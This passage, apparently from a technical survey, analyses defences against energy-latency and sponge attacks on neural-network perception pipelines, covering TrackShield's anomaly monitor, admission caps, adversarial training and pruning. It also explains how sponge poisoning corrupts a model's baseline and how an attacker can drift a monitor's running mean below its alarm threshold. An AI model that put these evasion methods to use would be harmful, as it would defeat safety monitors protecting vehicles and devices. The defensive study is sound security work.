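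| Candidate count | Just before NMS | One frame | NMS floods | Tracks that build up over time |
| Track count | Tracker | A few frames | Attacks such as SlowTrack | Slow steps before the tracker |
| Task backlog | Radar scheduler | Seconds | False targets that need checking | Noise jamming, wrong labels |

The radar row is an inference from how schedulers work, not a test result.

Battery readings are the easiest to get and the least informative. A phone with a 15 watt-hour battery that draws 1.5 watts loses one percentage point every six minutes. If sponge poisoning raised the phone's total power draw by 11.4%, as in the earlier example, the interval would shrink to about 5 minutes 23 seconds. A brighter screen could easily have the same effect. *A Study on Power Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2015) reports that the screen uses most of the power on most Android phones, and that the amount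 depends on its brightness and the colours it shows.

Power sensors respond faster, but they are still too slow to tell individual inferences apart. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) points out that at 100 readings a second, a 1-gigahertz processor runs about 10 million cycles between readings. A classifier that takes 1.3 milliseconds per picture could start and finish within that 10-millisecond gap.

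A timer shows directly whether a result is late, which matters most in a car, but it doesn't show why. TrackShield, a defence for trackers by Gu and colleagues, monitors counts instead, which don't depend on how fast the hardware is. Gu and colleagues rejected timing because a time threshold needs adjusting for every device and would also raise an alarm when the chip overheats or another program uses the processor.

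It also matters where the software counts boxes. If a detector reports at most 300 objects, the number of boxes leaving NMS looks the same in a moderate flood and a severe one. The number entering NMS has a much higher maximum. In the Groundswell tests it rose from 101 to about 19,000, which even a crude threshold would detect.

Early-exit depth is harder to interpret for a single input. In the GateDrain experiment, the device sent 46.3% of ordinary pictures to the server because it was unsure of them, so sending one picture is little evidence of an attack. Sending twenty in a row would be suspicious if the pictures were unrelated, because this would happen by chance in only about one in five million sequences of 20. But successive frames of the same difficult scene are related and could produce such a run without an attacker.

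### A baseline that already includes the attack

A monitor identifies high energy use by comparing readings with a baseline, and most monitors take that baseline from the device itself. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with the model before it reaches the phone. Sponge poisoning defeats the monitor's method because every reading from the first day, including those used for the baseline, contains the extra energy.

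In the strongest case described earlier, poisoning raised a face classifier's energy use from 63% to 98% of the maximum. A monitor calibrated on the poisoned model would have 98% as its baseline and never raise an alarm.

The baseline for comparison has to come from outside the device. A developer could measure the density of an earlier version of the same model, or of a small batch of clean models trained for the purpose. Someone who paid another company to train the model may have neither, but could still treat a density of 98% as suspicious if similar networks usually reach 60 to 80%. SkipSponge is easier to detect because it edits a finished model, so comparing that model with the original file would show the changed biases.

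### A running mean and a robust threshold

A fixed threshold rarely works, because twelve tracks may be unusual on an empty road and normal at a busy junction. TrackShield therefore keeps a running mean of each signal and updates it after each acceptable frame:

μ_t = (1 − α) × μ_(t−1) + α × x_t

where x_t is the new reading and μ_t the updated mean. Gu and colleagues set α to 0.02, so each new frame counts for 2% of the mean and older frames gradually lose their influence.

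The monitor also has to know how much the signal normally varies. The standard deviation is a poor choice here because one extreme reading can inflate it. TrackShield uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of recent readings from their own median. It calculates a scale s and a score z:

s = 1.4826 × MAD + 0.05 × median

z = (x_t − μ_(t−1)) / s

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when readings follow a bell curve. The second term stops tiny changes from triggering an alarm when the signal has barely moved for a while. (TrackShield also sets a minimum for s, which does not matter in the example below.)

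Suppose the last nine frames had 18, 20, 19, 21, 20, 22, 20, 19 and 21 tracks, and the running mean is 20. The median is also 20. The distances from it are 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, and their median is 1, so

s = 1.4826 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 2.48

A frame with 24 tracks scores (24 − 20) / 2.48, or about 1.6, and moves the mean to 20.08. A frame with 45 tracks scores about 10, which is above the alarm threshold of 6. TrackShield raises an alarm and leaves this frame out of the mean so that the attack does not become part of the baseline.

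Now suppose a brief glitch had put 200 tracks in the ninth frame. The MAD would still be 1, and 45 tracks would still stand out. But the average would rise to 40 and the standard deviation to about 60, so 45 tracks would look normal by those measures.

TrackShield applies this method to six signals:

- the number of tracks
- its change since the last frame
- the number of detections that match no track
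- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections
- the share of tracks that find a match
- the share of detections that find a match

The first four measures are suspicious when they rise, and the two shares are suspicious when they fall. The median share of matched tracks was 0.52 during attacks, compared with 0.70 on ordinary video, and the share of matched detections was 0.25, compared with 0.55. The monitor adds up the suspicious scores, giving half weight to the share of matched detections, and compares the total with the threshold.

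Adding the scores makes weak attacks easier to detect, but it also makes false alarms more likely when an ordinary event affects several signals together. If five people step into view at once, the tracker goes from 20 tracks to 25. The number of tracks alone scores only 2.0. If that number normally changes by about one per frame, the sudden growth scores another 3.4, bringing the total to 5.4. The product of tracks and detections would also rise, which would probably push the total past 6.

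### False alarms at 30 frames per second

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours of driving, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one frame in 11 million.

Even one false alarm per 100 hours might be too many, because attacks are rare. If a fleet of cars was attacked once every 100,000 hours, a monitor with that false alarm rate would raise 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. Researchers in intrusion detection use the term "base-rate fallacy" for ignoring how rare attacks are.

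The usual remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and false alarms would occur about once in 9,000 hours. TrackShield treats an anomaly as sustained when at least three of the last five frames exceed the threshold. With independent errors, this would happen by chance about once in 900 hours.

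But errors in video are not independent, because a crowd outside a station, for example, is still there in the next frame. All 108 wrongly flagged frames could come from a single crowd that stays in view for 3.6 seconds, and that crowd would trigger a three-frame test as easily as an attack would. The test would then reduce 108 false alarms an hour to one, not to the one in 9,000 hours expected if errors were independent. It is still useful against isolated errors, such as a momentary one when five people step into view.

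### Malware detection from power readings

Researchers tried to detect malicious software by its energy use long before anyone described sponge examples. *Google Android* (2009), a review of the platform's security, describes several early systems. A design from 2005 estimated each program's energy use from its processor load and disk accesses. Jacoby and Davis followed in 2006 with a battery-based intrusion detector. B-SIPS combined unusual battery readings with known signs of attack in network traffic.

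*Detecting Energy-Greedy Anomalies and Mobile Malware Variants* (Kim, Smith and Shin, 2008) proposed recording a device's power consumption over time and turning the readings into a signature. The system recognised malware by comparing a new signature with stored ones using the chi-squared distance, a standard measure of how far two sets of values differ. *Intrusion Detection on Smartphones* (2012) reports that in basic experiments on an HP iPAQ, a handheld computer, the system classified 99% of mobile malware correctly. This figure doesn't measure how often the system would flag a harmless program as malware. *MODELZ* (Kim, Shin and Pillai, 2011) monitored both the running programs and the battery, because antivirus software that relies on signatures of known malware cannot recognise a new battery-draining program.

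Hoffmann, Neumann and Holz (2013) questioned the method in *Mobile Malware Detection Based on Energy Fingerprints: A Dead End?* Work continued on ordinary computers, where *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) measured power on all the lines to the motherboard and processor. This gives cleaner readings than a phone's battery indicator, but a phone owner can't easily attach the sensors it requires.

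Phone makers also have to decide which app to blame for draining the battery. *E-Android* describes malicious apps that use Android's communication between programs to make innocent apps use up power. The phone's battery screen then lists the innocent apps as the cause.

Monitoring resource use is less effective at detecting an attack on a neural network than at detecting malware, because the phone still runs the same app and the same network. The 2005 design would miss an attack that reduces the number of zeros in the network's calculations, since neither processor load nor disk access changes. Such an attack might change the power signature by a few per cent, which is less than the effect of a warmer chip. These methods are more promising against attacks that force long outputs, because those keep the processor busy for much longer.

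### Ordinary photographs as dense as sponge images

Activation density looks like a better signal for attacks that reduce the number of zero activations, because it measures what they change. In their survey, Gu and colleagues list it as a low-overhead warning sign that works for many kinds of network, citing Müller and Quiring's study of flat images. That study measured density in detail but did not build or test a monitor.

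Müller and Quiring's figures suggest that a monitor would work poorly on some networks. For ResNet-18, the average density was 0.592 on 50,000 ordinary photographs, and 0.668 and 0.672 on images from the two Cambridge searches. The 100 densest ordinary photographs averaged 0.680. An alarm threshold of 0.67 would therefore flag many of those 100, giving a false-alarm rate on the order of 0.1%. That could be acceptable on a phone that classifies a few dozen pictures a day, but images from a video camera pointed at the sky could exceed the threshold for minutes at a time.

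MobileNet-V2 has a similar overlap. Its densest photographs averaged a density of 0.669, compared with 0.672 and 0.651 for images from the two searches. On the three DenseNets, the densest photographs averaged 0.025 to 0.043 below the images from the searches, so a threshold should cause fewer false alarms on those networks. Photographs that are dense for one network also tend to be dense for others, so a second network would often flag the same photographs and remove few false alarms.

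The average density over many pictures is more informative than the density for a single picture. If a photo app's density stays at 0.67 across 1,000 varied pictures, somebody is probably choosing the pictures or has tampered with the model. A monitor that uses this average responds slowly, but an attack that adds 3% to the energy used per picture also takes a long time to do any damage.

### Signatures on a small vehicle

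Experiments on small vehicles by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a car can tell some kinds of attack apart by monitoring its steering together with its processing time and frame rate. When they replaced the steering commands after the network had run, steering deviated by 0.72 on average, while processing time rose by only 2.1% and the frame rate hardly changed. Delaying or dropping frames sharply reduced the frame rate but hardly affected the steering.

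Processing time alone would not have been enough to tell altered pixels from dropped frames. A simple one-step method of altering pixels raised processing time by 24% and lowered the frame rate by 21%. Dropped frames raised processing time by a similar 25% but lowered the frame rate by 75%.

The experiments did not include a detector flood. It would probably resemble delayed frames, with slow processing and a low frame rate but little immediate change in steering. A faulty camera cable or an overheated processor could produce the same signature, so the car could use it to detect slow perception but not to confirm an attack.

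Nguyen and colleagues propose matching each signature to a response, but they did not build or test a detector. They found that the signatures changed in light below 50 lux, and that the vehicle's normal driving varied more above 3 metres per second, which made attacks harder to recognise. Both are a concern for real roads, where cars drive at night and much faster than 3 metres per second.

### TrackShield's limits and its monitor

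TrackShield is the most thorough test of this kind of monitoring in a perception pipeline. It defends the tracker against SlowTrack, which fills it with false tracks, and it responds in three ways:

1. If a frame's total score exceeds the threshold, TrackShield lets the tracker start at most 15 new tracks, beginning with the most confident detections.
2. If at least three of the last five frames exceed the threshold, it also deletes suspicious tracks. A track is suspicious if at least two of three conditions hold: it is less than three frames old, it has fewer than two matches since it started, or its confidence is below 0.3.
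3. Whatever the monitor reports, fixed limits restrict how many tracks and detections the tracker may compare.

ByteTrack, the tracker in the main tests, matches objects in three rounds. From ordinary video, Gu and colleagues set the fixed limits at 24 tracks and 20 detections for one round, 4 and 19 for another, and 2 and 4 for the last. The tracker can therefore make at most

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

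comparisons per frame. Without the limits, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections would allow more than 800,000 in a single round.

The table shows the effects of the limits and the monitor separately. The tests used the Jetson board and the street video described earlier. A frame counted as late if it took more than 50 milliseconds in total. Gu and colleagues chose 50 milliseconds because the pipeline took longer than 33 milliseconds even without an attack.

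| Input and defence | Tracks | Tracking time | Late frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary, limits and monitor | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, limits and monitor | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

With the monitor alone, every frame was still late. The fixed limits, which apply whether or not an attack is detected, removed most of the delay. The monitor then halved the remaining tracking time, entirely by deleting tracks. Its cap of 15 new tracks had no effect in this case, because the fixed limits already let through at most four detections that could start a new track.

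The drop in late frames from 79.6% to 0.7% depends partly on the choice of deadline. With the limits alone, 99% of frames finished within 58.4 milliseconds, so almost all would have met a 60-millisecond deadline. With the complete defence, 99% finished within 48.8 milliseconds.

In similar tests on five other videos, the defence reduced tracking time by a factor of 24.5 to 26.9. On the version of BoT-SORT with a second neural network, tracking time fell only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, because that network processed every detection before the limits took effect.

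### How accuracy depends on the alarm threshold

The next table shows how often the monitor intervened at each threshold. The accuracy score is MOTA, which was 57.57% on the same ordinary video without a defence.

| Threshold | Interventions, ordinary frames | Interventions, attacked frames | Score on ordinary video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 17.43% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 56.51% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 91.8% | 56.75% |
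| 10 | 0.5% | 91.2% | 56.75% |

At the most aggressive threshold, the monitor intervened on almost every ordinary frame and the score fell sharply. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report this drop as from 57.19 to 14.70, presumably based on an earlier version of the experiment.

The cause is a flaw in the rule for deleting tracks. Every new track is less than three frames old and has fewer than two matches, so it meets two of the conditions for deletion however confident the detector is. While the alarm lasts, the tracker cannot start following anyone new. At threshold 4, it missed 9,938 of 12,075 real objects. When Gu and colleagues exempted new tracks from deletion in their first frame and relaxed the rule on matches, the score at this threshold recovered to 56.99%.

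A threshold of 8 or 10 looks much better, but the monitor would still intervene on 0.5% of ordinary frames, or 540 an hour at 30 frames per second. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from two frames out of 400, about 13 seconds of video. Gu and colleagues also set the limits and the baseline using ordinary frames from the same video, so the monitor could intervene more often on an unfamiliar street.

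The high detection rate has a limitation too, because the attack was easy to detect. It could change pixels without limit and created hundreds of false objects per frame. Its designers had also computed it against a tracker without the defence.

During the attack, the defended tracker was fast but missed almost every real object. At threshold 10, the defence cut the number of false objects from 189,508 to 44, but raised the number of real objects missed from 8,263 to 12,047, out of 12,075. Gu and colleagues argue that a degraded result delivered on time at least allows the rest of the car's software to respond, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves it acting on old information. That holds only if the tracker also reports that it is under attack, because the planner could otherwise treat an almost empty list of objects as an empty road.

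The response can do more harm than the attack. On one video, SlowTrack barely worked, but TrackShield cut the average number of tracks from 50.2 to 4.0, so most of the real objects probably disappeared along with the false ones.

### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to raise its baseline slowly. Suppose the monitor measures only the number of tracks, with the running mean of 20 and the scale of 2.48 from the example above. If the attacker always keeps the count 10 above the mean, the score is about 4, below the threshold of 6. Each frame raises the mean by 2% of 10, or 0.2 tracks. After one minute at 30 frames per second, the mean has risen by 360, and the monitor accepts almost 400 tracks as normal.

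TrackShield should resist this method because it does not update the baseline from frames in which a fixed limit takes effect. Those limits are close to the largest numbers in ordinary video, so the baseline could not rise far beyond them. Gu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They name the steps that the limits do not cover, such as the network that compares appearances, as possible targets.

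An attacker can also spread the extra work over several stages. In the TrackShield tests, 99% of ordinary frames finished within 41.4 milliseconds. If each stage took 25% longer, that time would rise to about 52 milliseconds and some frames would be late, but the increase in any one stage might be mistaken for the effect of a busy street.

An attacker may be able to drain a sensor's battery without slowing the sensor down. Raptis and Stratigopoulos study a spiking network that updates its prediction at every time step. They measure how soon the prediction first matches the final one, and require a stealthy attack to keep any added delay below a chosen limit. The user then gets the answer almost as quickly as before, but the network uses more energy. A monitor that counts spikes could detect this attack, though one that only measures response time would miss it.

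Ordinary inputs can resemble attacks. Gu and colleagues give the examples of a crowded scene and a reasoning problem that needs a long answer. They conclude that monitoring has to be combined with enforced limits, which don't depend on recognising the attacker's intentions.

### What an alarm should trigger

On a phone, a false alarm does little harm if the response is mild. The phone could pause an app's background inference, tell the owner which app is using the energy, and ask before continuing an unusually long reply. If every inference has high density or energy use, pausing the current one won't help, because a poisoned model will have the same problem with the next picture. The developer then needs to check the model against a clean version and replace it.

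In a vehicle, the alarm must not depend on the processing pipeline that the attack slows down. At 30 frames per second, an alarm that waits for three suspicious frames takes 0.1 seconds. If an attack stretches the processing of each frame to 0.9 seconds, the alarm takes 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres. A separate timer that starts when the camera captures a frame could raise the alarm as soon as the frame's deadline passes, without waiting for processing to finish.

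The response should depend on how long the delay lasts. After one late frame, the car can discard old frames and rely more on its other sensors. If the delay continues, it can increase the distance to the car ahead, slow down and alert the driver, and stop only if it can no longer perceive the road reliably. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest lowering the picture's resolution or restarting a stalled program. Restarting would briefly leave the car without that program, and a pattern projected onto a wall would still be there afterwards. Emergency braking on every alarm would be worse than the delay, because an attacker could easily use it to stop traffic and ordinary crowds could also trigger it.

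A radar with a growing backlog may be facing false targets or a large group of real aircraft, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish them. In the earlier example, where 250 checks arrived per second and the radar could make 200, the backlog would pass 100 after two seconds. The alarm should not make the radar discard unchecked targets, because that would help real aircraft hide among false ones. The radar could instead check all the targets in one direction together, reserve some time for searching and warn the operator. It could also change its waveform so that copies of old pulses no longer match its filter. If the backlog then shrinks, any targets that remain are more likely to be real.

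## Limiting how much work an input can cause

A limit on computation applies to every input, so unlike a monitor, it does not have to distinguish an attack from a busy street. Gu and colleagues report that prompts designed to make language models reason at great length got past three kinds of detector in 98.4 to 99.8% of cases, but no prompt can make a model write more tokens than the software running it permits. The disadvantage of a limit is that legitimate inputs sometimes need more computation than it allows.

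### Cutting off an inference that takes too long

Shumailov and colleagues proposed that a device abandon any inference that exceeds a limit based on ordinary inputs. The limit is hard to choose. Suppose a phone's translator usually writes 20 tokens, has a limit of 600, and needs more than 120 for only one ordinary sentence in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 120 reduces the largest possible slowdown from 30-fold to sixfold, but that one sentence now ends in an error message. The error may appear several times a day for someone who translates contracts and never for someone who translates menus.

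The limit also doesn't fully prevent the attack, because translating a crafted sentence up to the limit still uses about six times the usual energy.

A threshold in seconds or joules that suits one machine may not suit another. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes measured energy and latency that differed by up to 10 times between two similarly configured servers. A limit on a count, such as the number of tokens, does not have this problem.

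Only software that counts a model's tokens and stops it at a limit guarantees a maximum output length. Gu and colleagues describe two other ways to shorten output. An instruction to reason concisely shortened replies by about 48%, and an adjustment to a model's parameters cut its reasoning on school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225. Both save work on ordinary questions, but the model can still write longer replies, and an attacker may be able to remove or change the instruction.

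A strict limit on requests can harm honest users. The GateDrain attack makes devices send more pictures to a shared server. One defence against it gives each client an allowance of requests and can add a joint allowance for all unregistered clients, in case the attacker uses many false identities. With the joint allowance, 99% of honest requests finished within 85 milliseconds instead of about 1.7 seconds, but the server rejected 52.1% of honest requests from unregistered clients, up from 2.8%. Devices whose requests were rejected had to rely on their own small models, and estimated accuracy across all honest clients fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

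### Limits before, after and during NMS

Chen and colleagues, who designed the Overload attack, divide non-maximum suppression (NMS) into filtering the candidates, sorting them, calculating the overlap of every pair and discarding the duplicates. When an attack floods NMS with candidates, most of the delay comes from calculating the overlaps. An admission cap limits how many candidates reach that step, while an emission cap limits how many boxes leave NMS, by which time the detector may already have made all the comparisons. The table compares the two caps for 19,000 candidates, about as many as the strongest Groundswell pattern produced.

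| Limit | Comparisons | Stages it protects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 million | None |
| Admit the 1,000 most confident candidates | 0.5 million | NMS and the tracker |
| Compare all candidates, then report at most 300 boxes | 180 million | The tracker |
| Stop NMS once it has kept 300 boxes | At most 5.7 million | NMS and the tracker |

Gu and colleagues point out that the NMS software commonly used with YOLO detectors finds all the boxes it would keep and only then shortens the list, as in the third row.

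An ordinary driving picture has about 100 candidates, so a cap of 1,000 leaves plenty of room. At the speed of the Groundswell test, the half-million comparisons would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. This is an estimate, and Gu and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured NMS time under attack with different admission caps. The cap also does not protect accuracy, because it removes a real pedestrian if the false candidates have higher confidence.

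A timeout limits the elapsed time directly, but leaves the detector with missing or partial results. It also has to interrupt the step that is taking too long. The timeout in Ultralytics, the software behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, only skips the remaining pictures in a batch once time runs out, so it doesn't help a car that processes one picture at a time.

The two kinds of cap are the same for a language model's output, because each token requires one pass through the network. Capping the output does not limit the time the model spends processing the input.

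### EVADE's tests of defences

The EVADE framework from *Latency NMS Attacks* included a test of an emission cap, which limits the number of reported boxes. Gu and colleagues report that lowering the cap from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes reported under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. An ordinary picture gave 6 boxes with the old limit and 5 with the new one.

With a limit of 10, no attack could have produced more than 10 boxes, so the fall was largely inevitable. The test shows that the cap reduces the tracker's work, but not that NMS runs faster. If a tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, 300 detections per frame could lead to as many as 9,000 tracks and 2.7 million matrix entries, compared with 300 tracks and 3,000 entries for 10 detections per frame.

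Knowing about this cap would not help an attacker exceed it, but the cap has a serious drawback on the road. The researchers chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A busy junction can easily contain more than ten vehicles and pedestrians.

They also tried cleaning the picture before detection. PDM-Pure does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and may also remove an attacker's faint pattern. On YOLOv8n, a very small detector, it reduced the number of boxes left after NMS to 5 for all four attacks, the same as for an ordinary picture. On two other detectors the number was 4 or 5. Fewer false candidates probably reached NMS too, but the researchers did not count those. Diffusion models usually need much more computation than a small detector, so running one on every frame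 could itself delay a car's perception.

JPEG compression discards fine detail and takes far less work. It did nearly as well on YOLOv8n, except that 55 boxes remained under the Overload attack. On YOLOv12n, 64 boxes remained under the Daedalus attack.

The researchers did not test either method against an attacker who included the cleaning step when searching for a pattern. Experiments on GateDrain with twelve simple methods, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing, suggest that this gap matters. When the attacker took the method into account, devices again sent at least 99.8% of attacked pictures to the server.

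This result also casts doubt on DefQ, which changes the camera's JPEG settings to remove the DeepSloth pattern. DefQ restored the share of early exits to over 85%, but its designers only conjectured that such methods would withstand an informed attacker.

Shrinking the picture can limit the work even if the attacker knows about it. At 320 by 320 pixels, YOLOv5 proposes 6,300 boxes instead of 25,200 and makes at most a sixteenth as many comparisons. This may partly explain why a defence that adapts the picture size cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked YOLOv5-large. But shrinking the picture may also make distant pedestrians too small to detect.

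### An admission cap between detector and tracker

*TrackFlood* tests a layer that passes only the K most confident detections to the tracker. A second version divides the image into a grid and passes at most three detections per cell, because scattered false objects could use up a single limit for the whole image. Sorting and counting the detections takes far less time than tracking them.

The table shows results for ByteTrack under the weaker of the two attack strengths described earlier. "Detections kept" is the share of detections in ordinary frames that the layer lets through.

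| Detector | Limit | Detections kept | Time under attack, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR-l | 3 per cell | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26-n | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26-n | 3 per cell | 88% | 1.09 |

For RT-DETR, the limit of 10 discards 58% of ordinary detections to remove an 8% delay. That is a poor trade, especially as the attack at this strength did not make ByteTrack miss its 33-millisecond deadline. A limit might be worthwhile against the stronger attack, which did cause missed deadlines, but the researchers did not test the layer at that strength.

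The real loss may be smaller than 42%. RT-DETR produced 22.8 detections per frame on the same video where YOLO26 produced 6.0, so some of the discarded detections were probably mistakes or unimportant objects. The researchers counted detections without checking which were correct.

The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew the limit. Such an attacker could try to give the false objects higher confidence than the real ones, so that false objects filled the short list and no real ones reached the tracker. The layer does not stop false tracks from accumulating over successive frames, so the researchers suggest combining it with limits inside the tracker, such as TrackShield's.

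### Training a detector to produce fewer false objects

*Can't Slow Me Down* presents a defence that changes the detector itself through adversarial training. This training repeatedly computes small pixel changes that would cause errors and trains the network to give the right answer despite them. Latency attacks create false objects more easily in the background than on real objects, so the method concentrates the pixel changes in the background.

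The researchers matched the training to the hardware. With n candidates, NMS meets its deadline if

αn² / S + βn / B < T − T_network

where S is the speed at which the processor compares boxes, B the speed of data transfer between the graphics processor and the CPU, T the time available per frame, T_network the time the network takes, and α and β constants. The first term dominates on small boards and the second on desktop graphics cards. (The paper's formula for the largest permitted n has a sign error, which makes n fall as the deadline gets longer.)

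On a Jetson Orin NX board, the training raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The next table shows the loss in accuracy on driving pictures, using a standard detection score from 0 to 100. The attack is Overload, and the times come from a separate test on the same board.

| Detector | Score, ordinary pictures | Score, attacked pictures | Time per attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
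| YOLOv5s | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 | 87.7 → 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv8s | 53.4 → 39.3 | 5.7 → 36.0 | 21.7 → 18.1 ms |

The training saves YOLOv8s less than 4 milliseconds under attack and lowers its score on ordinary driving pictures by 14 points. The drop was smaller on everyday photographs, where YOLOv5s fell from 73.3 to 68.9. The main benefit of the training is that the detector still finds some real objects during an attack.

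The training keeps the average number of candidates within the hardware's capacity, but a single picture can still exceed it. The tests covered Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, but no attack designed specifically to defeat the training.

A similar method works on language models with early exits. Gu and colleagues report that it moved the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about where ordinary inputs exit. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

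### Pruning and fixed-time processing

Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. If the hardware or software skips them, they need no multiplications on any input, so an attack on zeros has a lower maximum energy use. Gu and colleagues report that pruning reduced the energy overhead of sponge poisoning from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy. These figures probably come from the motion-sensor experiments by Hasan and colleagues, where some energy readings were at or near zero, so the ratios may mean little. Nobody has tested the defence against an attacker who expects pruning and concentrates the extra activity in the parts that remain.

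The owner could instead try to repair the poisoned model, but *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* concludes that this may be too expensive for most users. This is a particular problem for customers who outsourced the training because they lacked the computing power for it.

Fixed-time processing takes the same time on ordinary and demanding inputs. Gu and colleagues describe a version of NMS that works this way. They designed it to stop outsiders from learning about a picture by timing the detector, and did not test it against a slowdown attack. Judging by the Groundswell timings, without an admission cap YOLOv5 on the RTX 3090 would need more than 60 milliseconds for every picture instead of 15. With a cap of 1,000 candidates, the fixed time could be close to the ordinary one.

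A chip that never skips zeros similarly prevents attacks on activation sparsity. In the Cambridge simulation, however, this defence would increase MobileNet-V2's energy use by 22% on every photograph, whereas the attack added 2.9%.

Detectors without NMS run in nearly constant time with much less overhead. *Can't Slow Me Down* timed DETR and RT-DETR on grids containing up to 100 copies of a picture, and their running time hardly changed. The test used ordinary objects. The tracker that processes such a detector's output still needs its own limits.

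### Why a limit on each stage may not protect the whole pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has a deadline of 50 milliseconds and four stages that normally take 5 milliseconds each. The designer caps each stage at 15 milliseconds to allow for difficult pictures. In ordinary traffic, the four stages rarely reach their caps together. If an attacker makes them do so, the pipeline takes 60 milliseconds and misses the deadline, although no stage exceeds its cap.

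A stage without a cap can also cause the delay. TrackShield's limits had no effect on the second neural network in BoT-SORT, which runs before the limits take effect.

The designer can cap the work in each stage so that the stages' maximum times add up to less than the deadline, or give each frame one time budget and let later stages use only what is left. Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been shown to limit the work an attack causes all the way from the sensor to the final outcome, such as a missed deadline or a collision.

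### Why the slowest run is not a proven worst case

The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on particular hardware. Timing the program on a million pictures does not establish this limit, because the next picture may take longer. *TrackFlood* warns that a schedule is unsafe if it assumes a fixed maximum execution time for the tracker based on ordinary inputs.

Attack results can mislead in the same way. YOLOv5's 25,200 candidates allow about 318 million comparisons, but an engineer who treated the strongest Groundswell pattern as the worst case would plan for only 180 million.

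A proof needs a maximum number of operations and a maximum time for each. Admission caps can limit the number of operations in NMS and tracking. Shumailov and colleagues calculated a related maximum for image classifiers, the highest activation density that any possible picture could cause. The time per operation is harder to bound because it depends on memory access and on other programs using the same hardware.

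Engineers sometimes plan with two time estimates, one for normal operation and a more cautious one for critical tasks. If a task exceeds the normal estimate, the system drops less important work to keep the critical tasks on time. In a car, it could pause the entertainment system's speech recognition to give the tracker more time, if the two share a processor.

### Limits for a phone, a vehicle and a radar

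A phone needs a limit on the length of each reply and an energy allowance for work the owner did not ask for. Suppose an assistant that reads incoming messages draws 6.3 watts while writing and is limited to 10 seconds of writing per message and 1% of a 15 watt-hour battery (540 joules) per day. Each hostile message then uses at most 63 joules, and the allowance covers eight of them. After that, the assistant waits until the owner asks for a summary, so summaries of genuine messages are delayed too. Neither limit stops a poisoned photo filter from using extra energy while the owner is using it.

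A vehicle needs caps on how many items enter non-maximum suppression (NMS) and each matching round in the tracker, plus a deadline that triggers its fallback if missed. The maker should base the caps on crowded streets, because caps based on an average street would be too low. Exempting pedestrians from the caps would help protect them, but an attacker could then flood the tracker with false pedestrians. A separate, larger cap for pedestrians would at least limit how many the tracker has to process.

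In a radar, the most useful limit is on antenna time. The radar in the earlier example, which reserves 30% of its time for 60 confirmation checks per second, could rotate these checks among its 180 directions. It would then check each direction at least every three seconds, however many false targets the jammer created there. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second would travel at most 900 metres before the radar checked its direction. The radar would also need to reserve some tracks for new or urgent targets, or convincing false targets could fill them all. These limits would not help against noise jamming.
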